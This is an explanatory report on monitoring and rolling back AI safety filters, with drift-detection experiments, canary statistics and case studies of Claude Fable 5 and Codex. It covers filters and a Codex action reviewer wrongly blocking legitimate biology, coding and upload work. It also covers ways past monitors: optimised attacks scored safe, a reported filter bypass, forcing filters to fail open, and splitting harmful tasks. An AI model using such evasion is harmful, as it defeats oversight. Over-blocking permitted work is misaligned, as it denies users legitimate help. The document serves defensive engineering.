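The usual limits for a single KS test are too low for a monitor that repeats the test after every exchange, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those values.

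The number of reference scores also affects detection. In one of Leong's comparisons, the limit was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500, so a D of 0.20 would set off an alarm only with 500. When reworded harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of the traffic, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500.

### Four filters and 800 streams

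Leong's main experiment tested this monitor on four filters: a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, KoalaAI's Text-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind. Testing each filter with five kinds of change, 20 random orders and two window sizes gave 800 streams. The table shows the average delay in prompts and the share of unchanged streams that set off a false alarm.

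| Filter | Reworded | Singlish | Long context | Public jailbreaks | Attack suffix | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

No filter had the shortest delay for every change, so a developer has to measure the delay for each filter. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 prompts with a window of 200.

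In 732 of the 800 streams (91.5%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change. Leong also paired each stream with one that had no change, and counted a detection only if the monitor raised no alarm on the unchanged stream. That removed 38 detections and left 694, or 86.8% of the 800 streams.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 streams, so neither figure reflects missed changes. Every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. The false-alarm rates may be underestimates, because the unchanged streams all used the same 500 prompts, which were also in one of the streams used to set the limit. A service with a million exchanges a day would go through 2,000 stretches of 500, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. The developer would therefore have to set the limit using much longer streams.

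### Counting likely errors

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates how often the filter is wrong. Two small probes, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones, read the filter's internal activations and estimate the probability that each verdict agrees with the company's policy. The monitor counts verdicts with an estimated probability below 95% or below 50%, and raises an alarm if either count stays above its normal rate. Because it counts the two kinds of verdict separately, an alarm also suggests whether the filter is missing more harm or blocking more harmless exchanges.

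The researchers tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with exchanges from WildGuardMix, a public dataset. Each run introduced one of ten categories of harm that the probes hadn't seen in training. After 2,000 ordinary items, the new category's share of the stream rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The researchers ran each category ten times and compared the monitor with a KS test on the filter's scores.

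| Monitor | Changes detected | Median attack share at first alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and Topcu's monitor | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The new monitor raised an alarm a median of about 7,300 items after attacks began to rise, by which time roughly 420 items from the new category had arrived. The KS test took a median of about 8,500 items, by which time roughly 570 from the new category had arrived.

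This result doesn't establish that the new monitor is better. The researchers allowed both monitors false alarms in up to 30% of unchanged streams, but the KS test had none. With a more sensitive threshold, it would have raised some alarms earlier, perhaps early enough to close the gap. Its lower quartile and median were both 13.4%, which suggests it checked the stream only at widely spaced points. The KS test is also easier to set up, because it needs only the scores, while the probes need labelled examples and access to the filter's activations.

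### How closely the streams resemble real traffic

In Leong's streams, all the traffic changed at once, mostly from harmless to harmful prompts. Even a filter that recognised every harmful prompt would have set off the alarm, so the experiment tested whether the monitor detected a change in scores, not a decline in the filter's performance. The monitor also raised alarms in the long-context streams, where the software cut each text to 1,000 characters and thereby removed the harmful part from 200 of the 300 texts.

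Real traffic also varies even when every prompt is harmless. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and program code, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit using a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A company's reference period therefore has to include its usual range of users, and probably both weekdays and weekends.

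Sandoval and Topcu's gradual increase is more realistic, but they added only one category at a time, on a fixed schedule, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested drift on a live service. Their attack shares are also far higher than most services are likely to see. If attacks make up a share m of new traffic and G is the distribution of their scores, then:

F_new(x) = (1 − m)F_old(x) + mG(x)

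|F_new(x) − F_old(x)| = m|G(x) − F_old(x)| ≤ m

An attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic can change the underlying cumulative distribution of filter scores by at most 0.001 at any score. Even a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test at the 5% level would need about 3.7 million scores from each period for a difference that small to be significant. In a simulation by Leong, the KS monitor with a window of 100 needed an attack share of 20% to detect at least 80% of changes.

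Methods that add up small differences over time can detect rarer attacks. One of them, CUSUM, detected an attack share of 4% in the same simulation after about 930 exchanges. But on mixed harmless traffic, it raised false alarms in every stream in one run and in only 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong hasn't explained the difference.

A monitor can also miss a common attack. Leong streamed 22 attacks optimised to make DeBERTa score harmful prompts as safe, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The same attacks raised Llama Guard's scores, and a monitor on those scores detected the change in 14 runs. A second filter can therefore help, because an attack that gets normal-looking scores from one filter may get unusual scores from another.

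### Labelling a sample after an alarm

After an alarm, reviewers have to find out what changed. The KS test shows where the scores differ. Suppose 4% of scores normally fall between 0.3 and 0.5, and now 9% do. Reviewers can read 100 random exchanges from that range. If the usual traffic has continued, about 56 of them belong to the increase. If most of the sample is chemistry homework, the service probably has new users. If it contains dozens of harmful requests that the filter allowed, there is probably a new attack. Reviewers also need a sample from the rest of the traffic to estimate the filter's error rates.

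Sandoval and Topcu measured how many new labels it takes to repair their system's probes by retraining them. These probes also correct the filter by reversing verdicts that are probably wrong. They allowed up to four repair attempts, each of which added 300 labels, and set aside another 300 labels to check the result. A repair passed if recall was at most 5 percentage points below its pre-drift level and the false-positive rate was at most 5 points above its own pre-drift level.

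Of 100 cases of drift, 79 passed, 64 of them at the first attempt. Across all 100 cases, the median number of labels used was 600 and the mean was 870. A person taking a minute per label would need ten hours to provide 600, although in the study a language model supplied them. Without the limit on labels, 87 cases passed, and the other 13 failed even after the researchers had used every available item.

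Many of these repairs may not have been necessary. Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 successful cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. In those last 35 cases, the old probes must already have met the recall standard, since their recall was at least as high as that of the new probes that passed. The alarm had correctly detected a new kind of traffic, but the system was still catching enough of the harm, so it makes sense to label a sample and estimate the errors before retraining.

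After a repair, the researchers added the new category to the monitor's reference so that it wouldn't keep setting off alarms, but this can hide later drift. They tried five series of successive attacks, and in two of them the last attack set off no alarm. By then, attacks made up 54% of the reference in one series and 43% in the other. Leong recommends a reference that moves forward with time, which has a similar weakness because slow drift becomes part of the reference. A developer can guard against this by also comparing recent scores with the original reference every month or so.

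### Adjusting thresholds with conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide when a filter's score is too uncertain to act on. The error for each example is the distance between the filter's score and the correct label, so a harmless request with a harm score of 0.2 has an error of 0.2, and a harmful request with the same score has an error of 0.8. With 300 examples and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 271st as the cutoff.

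Suppose the cutoff is 0.35. If a new request has a harm score of 0.2, the label "harmless" has an error of 0.2 and "harmful" has an error of 0.8. Only "harmless" is within the cutoff, so the system allows the request. With a score of 0.5, both errors are 0.5 and neither label is within the cutoff, so the system abstains and can pass the request to a person or another filter. It also abstains if both labels are within the cutoff. As long as new traffic resembles the examples, the labels within the cutoff include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This share is called the coverage.

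Drift breaks that guarantee. The usual remedy is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic and recalculate the cutoff, which requires no new labels. Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old traffic from new using the filter's activations, and calculated the weights from its output. This failed for three of the four filters without producing an error message. The activations contained so many numbers that the model could separate the two groups perfectly. Every old example therefore looked equally unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight, so the cutoff hardly changed.

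Compressing the activations to 32 numbers per prompt raised coverage on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. However, all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test didn't isolate a change in wording or topic. Leong also didn't measure how often the system abstained. The higher coverage doesn't show that the filter made more correct decisions, because a cutoff high enough to include both labels for every request would give 100% coverage without deciding anything.

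## Releasing, correcting and rolling back a filter

When reviewers confirm that a filter has got worse, the developer has to repair it or go back to an earlier version. The fault does less damage if the new version has reached only a few users and the earlier one is ready to restore.

### Staged release

A staged release often begins with a shadow deployment, which shows how many exchanges the new filter would flag. The developer then runs a canary release, in which the new filter replaces the old one for perhaps 1% of users. If nothing goes wrong, the developer raises the share in steps, say to 10%, 50% and 100%.

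The service should assign each user to one version of the filter rather than choose a version for each exchange. If it chose at random each time, an attacker could resend a blocked request until it reached the weaker version, and the developer couldn't tell which version a complaint was about.

A filter that looks acceptable in internal tests can still disappoint users, as happened with a product setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic made medium reasoning effort the default after tests showed slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks, but users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

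Developers can also release a filter one platform at a time. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a new biology filter for Claude Fable 5 went live on the company's own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. The update made the filter less strict, so cloud customers got more wrong blocks until it reached them. When an update closes a gap, releasing it platform by platform leaves the gap open on the slower platforms, where attackers can still use it. A bypass with a high severity rating may therefore justify skipping stages.

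### What a canary can detect

Suppose the old filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of exchanges and the canary handles 10,000. If the new version is no worse, the developer should expect 5 wrong blocks, but the count will vary by chance. For an expected count of μ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k or more:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

If the alarm goes off at 10 wrong blocks and the expected number, μ, is 5, the probability of a false alarm is 3.2%. If the new version has doubled the false-positive rate, μ is 10 and the alarm goes off only 54% of the time, so nearly half of such releases would pass.

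The table compares this canary with one ten times as large. An alarm at 64 gives the larger canary the same false-alarm probability.

| True false-positive rate | Expected in 10,000 | Chance of 10 or more | Expected in 100,000 | Chance of 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (unchanged) | 5 | 3.2% | 50 | 3.2% |
| 0.075% | 7.5 | 22% | 75 | 91% |
| 0.10% | 10 | 54% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 0.15% | 15 | 93% | 150 | over 99.9% |

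The larger canary does better because chance variation grows more slowly than the expected count. Its alarm threshold can be set 28% above the expected count, while the smaller canary's must be set at double.

It is better to check once after 10,000 exchanges, which is enough to catch a severe fault, and again after 100,000. Together, the two checks give a false alarm at most 6.4% of the time. Testing ten separate batches of 10,000 and stopping at the first with 10 or more wrong blocks would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 28%.

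The extra exchanges do little harm. If the false-positive rate has doubled, the larger canary causes about 50 additional wrong blocks instead of 5, while a full release on a service with a million exchanges a day would cause 500 additional wrong blocks every day. The main drawback is the delay, because a 1% canary on that service needs ten days to collect 100,000 exchanges.

This calculation assumes that the developer knows the normal rate and that it applies to the canary's users. Comparing the canary with an equally large group that uses the old version at the same time is safer but requires more data. Suppose 10,000 exchanges in each group produce 10 wrong blocks with the new filter and 5 with the old one. If both filters had the same underlying rate, the new one would still produce at least 10 of the 15 wrong blocks about 15% of the time. With 100 wrong blocks against 50, the corresponding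 probability is less than 1 in 10,000. Wrong blocks also cluster, and all ten may come from one chemist's exchanges, so the developer should count the affected users too.

A canary release provides almost no information about how much harm the filter misses, because harmful exchanges are so rare. At 10 per million, even 100,000 exchanges contain only one on average. The developer has to measure recall by running the deny tests and saved attacks on the same version.

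### Preparing a rollback

A developer can restore an earlier filter only if they kept everything that affected its verdicts: the model's weights, the threshold, the word lists, any prompt and the surrounding software. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of coding agents by Ben Sghaier, Li, Adams and Hassan that shows why the surrounding software matters. The researchers kept the language model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the software around it, on 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. Some of that spread is probably chance, since there were only 50 tasks. But the study also found regressions in quality that every existing automated check had missed, because those checks tested the code and not the agent's behaviour.

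A probe needs particular care because it reads the activations of one model, and after a model update the same positions in the activations can carry different information. If the developer restores the old model but keeps the new probe, the probe will still produce scores, but they may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the software may not report an error. The developer should store each model with its probe and threshold, restore all three together and rerun the stored tests before sending traffic to them. The drawback is that a bad probe can force the developer to withdraw an improved model as well. With a separate classifier that reads only text, the developer can roll back the classifier and keep the new model.

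The developer should also set the rollback trigger before the release, for example 64 wrong blocks in the canary or any failed deny test on the live service. After months of work on a new version, a team can easily find reasons to wait for another day's data. One named person needs the authority to order the rollback without a meeting, and a deputy has to cover nights and holidays. Drift alarms are false too often to trigger a rollback automatically, but that person can use them as a cue to check the filter.

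Rehearsing a rollback shows whether the old version still runs and how long it takes to restore. If a faulty filter wrongly blocks 5% of exchanges on a service that handles a million a day, it makes about 35 wrong blocks a minute. That adds up to about 1,000 during a 30-minute rollback and more than 8,000 during a four-hour one. The rehearsal should be timed from the first alarm until the last server has switched over, since finding the right person may take longer than changing the software.

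Restoring an old filter can reopen a gap that the new one closed. The gap may now be more dangerous, because the attack may have become public since. The old filter passed the deny tests that existed then, but the developer has probably added more. Suppose the suite has grown from 1,160 requests to 1,200, and the old filter fails 31 of the 40 new ones. The developer then knows before rolling back which of these requests the old filter would let through. If they concern serious harm, it may be better to keep the new filter and raise its threshold slightly, or to restore the old one with a temporary rule that blocks the known attack. Both options need a quick run of the full suite, because a hurried fix can cause new errors.

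### Accounts flagged by mistake

Some services restrict an account after repeated blocks, and restoring the old filter doesn't lift those restrictions. Suppose a service restricts accounts after three blocks, and a faulty new filter raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. If errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has a 1.4% chance of being restricted under the old filter and an 88% chance under the faulty one.

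To undo this, the developer needs logs that record which filter version produced each block. A program can then find every account that the faulty version helped to restrict, rerun the stored requests through the restored filter and lift the restrictions that no longer apply. If the developer has deleted the requests, it can subtract the faulty version's blocks from each account's total. This would also lift the restrictions on some real attackers, but the restored filter can flag them again.

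When safety checks apply to whole accounts, a mistaken flag can cut off a user's access to a model, as happened with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the company's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in this area, and sometimes flagged legitimate work or work unrelated to security. To regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex, affected users, including those flagged by mistake, had to join a programme that verifies users' identity.

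OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests, so a mistake would affect only the request that caused it. But these checks can miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI still uses broader measures on its API. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, it may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity.

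Many users at first were not told that a weaker model was answering them. Only the newest test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice, although users could also find the model's name in API request logs. A poster in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out. OpenAI asked users to report requests that were wrongly rerouted, but people can report only those they notice, so silent rerouting makes a filter's false-positive rate look lower than it is. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI predicted that the safeguards would affect a very small share of all traffic, but gave no figure for harmless requests.

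### Failing open or closed

A filter can also break without a new release. If it crashes, times out or returns an empty verdict, the surrounding software can either let the exchange through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Suppose the filter on the same service is down for 20 minutes, during which about 13,900 exchanges arrive. If the system fails open, they all go unfiltered, and at 10 harmful exchanges per million, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.14. If it fails closed, it refuses about 13,900 requests, nearly all of them harmless. For a filter that blocks insults, failing open is clearly better.

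The averages are misleading for serious harms, because harmful requests may be more likely than others to break the filter, as in Leong's experiment with token limits. An attacker who notices this can make the filter fail on purpose, and the harmful share of unfiltered traffic will then be far above average. Failing closed is the safer choice for a filter against chemical weapons, even though a filter outage would then stop the service.

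*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex uses a model to review an agent's risky commands, file changes and network calls before they run. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, Codex fails closed, meaning it denies the action. This is a reasonable default for an agent because the user can usually do the blocked step by hand but may not be able to recover a deleted file.

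A third possibility is to send unchecked requests to a less capable model. Users then get a weaker answer instead of none, and attackers get less help. But the weaker model needs enough computing capacity for the extra traffic. If it normally answers 5% of requests, an outage of the filter would multiply its load by twenty.

These rules don't help if the filter returns "safe" for everything, because the software detects no error. Only deny tests on the live service will catch that fault. To test the rules, the developer can switch off the filter in a test copy of the system and check the results of the deny tests.

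The developer should also check how customers' software handles a blocked request. Companies that build on Claude through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code, with the reason for stopping in a separate field. A program that checks only for error codes will treat the block as a normal answer, the same mistake that hid the refusals in Maiorano's server tests.

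### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much wider than for any earlier model. A wide margin also helps against weak jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly extends what the filter allows gets through requests inside the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it.

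Biology had the widest margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while improving the filter. Blocked users got an answer from a less capable model, which made each wrong block less harmful and a strict filter easier to justify. This staged release differed from a canary because everyone got the new model at once and the company planned to loosen the filter over time.

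Press reports of the launch confuse two figures with different scopes. The first, under 5%, is a share of sessions. The second, about 0.05%, concerns a single safeguard, so it isn't a correction of the first.

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. No earlier version of the filter would have solved the problem, so the company trained a new classifier. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

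According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't judge how precise the figure is. The figure also covers only one known attack, and Anthropic gives none for attackers who adapt the technique to the new classifier. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, but the announcement includes no measurements from those tests.

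The fix wrongly blocked more routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic hasn't published how many more requests were affected. It's unclear whether the security benefit alone justified this. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model tested could produce the one attack demonstration in the report. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers little or nothing new, and programmers were disrupted by a fix that the government's order had made urgent. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor.

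The July classifier is also an example of a change that is hard to undo. Restoring the June version would have spared programmers the extra blocks, but it would have reopened the reported bypass just after the government had lifted its controls. The practical solution was to make the new classifier more precise.

Anthropic updated its biology filter in August. It rewrote the rules that define which content to block, described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks, where a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, because the same knowledge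 can be used for medicine or weapons.

The 85% reduction applies to all biology fallbacks, both correct and mistaken. Suppose the old filter redirected 1,000 requests, 990 harmless and 10 harmful. The updated filter would redirect 150.

| | Harmless, redirected | Harmful, redirected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Update, no harm missed | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Update, all harm missed | 150 | 0 | 150 |

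The published figure is consistent with both versions of the update. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content and research with possible harmful uses, but it hasn't published recall before or after the change. To show that the update doesn't miss more harmful content, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same saved attacks and publish recall for each. It would also need to test the new classifier on new attacks by people who know the new rules, because a more detailed list of permitted uses gives attackers more ways to make a harmful request look permitted.

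The number of fallbacks understates their effect on users. After one fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. The filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user may be unable to tell what caused the fallback. Counting the conversations affected, or the answers written by the weaker model, would measure the effect better.

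Anthropic's billing rules give a rough hint of how the false-positive rates of the biology and cybersecurity filters compare. Customers pay for a request that the biology filter stops before any answer appears, because, Anthropic explains, biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic doesn't charge for requests that the cybersecurity filter stops at that point. The cybersecurity filter therefore probably still has a higher false-positive rate, but the rates aren't public.

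### Codex in July 2026

A second Codex case concerns the model that reviews the agent's actions, not the monitors that reroute requests. Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that version 0.144.0 of the command-line tool, released on 9 July, gave this reviewer a new prompt. The reviewer then reportedly treated ordinary uploads of code to users' private repositories as data theft. Version 0.144.2 restored the earlier prompt on 13 July.

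The case is only partly confirmed, with better evidence for the rollback than for what went wrong. Vaughan quotes a release note for version 0.144.2 that mentions "rolling back a prompting regression" and the return of the previous review policy, but not blocked uploads. Vaughan also lists package publishing and password-changing scripts among the wrongly blocked actions, but gives no source for either. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), an independent release tracker, confirms the date of the first version but doesn't list a new review prompt among its changes. No published figure shows how many users the fault affected.

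According to the quoted note, OpenAI restored the policy, the format of the review requests and the behaviour of the tools together, which is sensible because an old prompt may not work with a new request format. But the correction came in a new version of a program that runs on users' own computers, so users got it only when they updated. Anyone who had pinned their installation to 0.144.0 to avoid unexpected changes would have kept the fault. A company that stores the prompt on its own servers can restore it for everyone at once.

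Wrong denials can also do more damage to an agent than to a chat. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer's documentation, explains that after a denial Codex tells the agent not to reach the same result by another route. Codex also interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within a rolling window of 50. If the reviewer wrongly denies 1% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, it would deny all of any three successive harmless actions once in a million times. If a bad prompt raised the rate to 20%, this would happen once in 125 times, an 8,000-fold increase from a 20-fold rise in wrong denials. Real denials cluster, so the actual increase would be smaller, but a count of interrupted turns could still be a sensitive alarm for a canary.

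Stored tests can catch a fault this basic, although Vaughan is right that no set of them can guarantee that a new prompt is better than the old one. If the new prompt wrongly denied even 5% of everyday actions, a suite of 100 independent must-allow tests drawn from everyday work would miss the problem only about 0.6% of the time. Uploading code to one's own repository is an obvious test to include.

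A canary would have been harder to fit into Codex's release schedule. According to Vaughan's account of the coding-agent study, Codex had 518 releases in 293 days, or nearly two a day. At that pace, a canary that needs a day to collect enough reviewed actions can't finish before the next version comes out. One remedy is to release the reviewer's prompt separately from the rest of the program, on a slower schedule.
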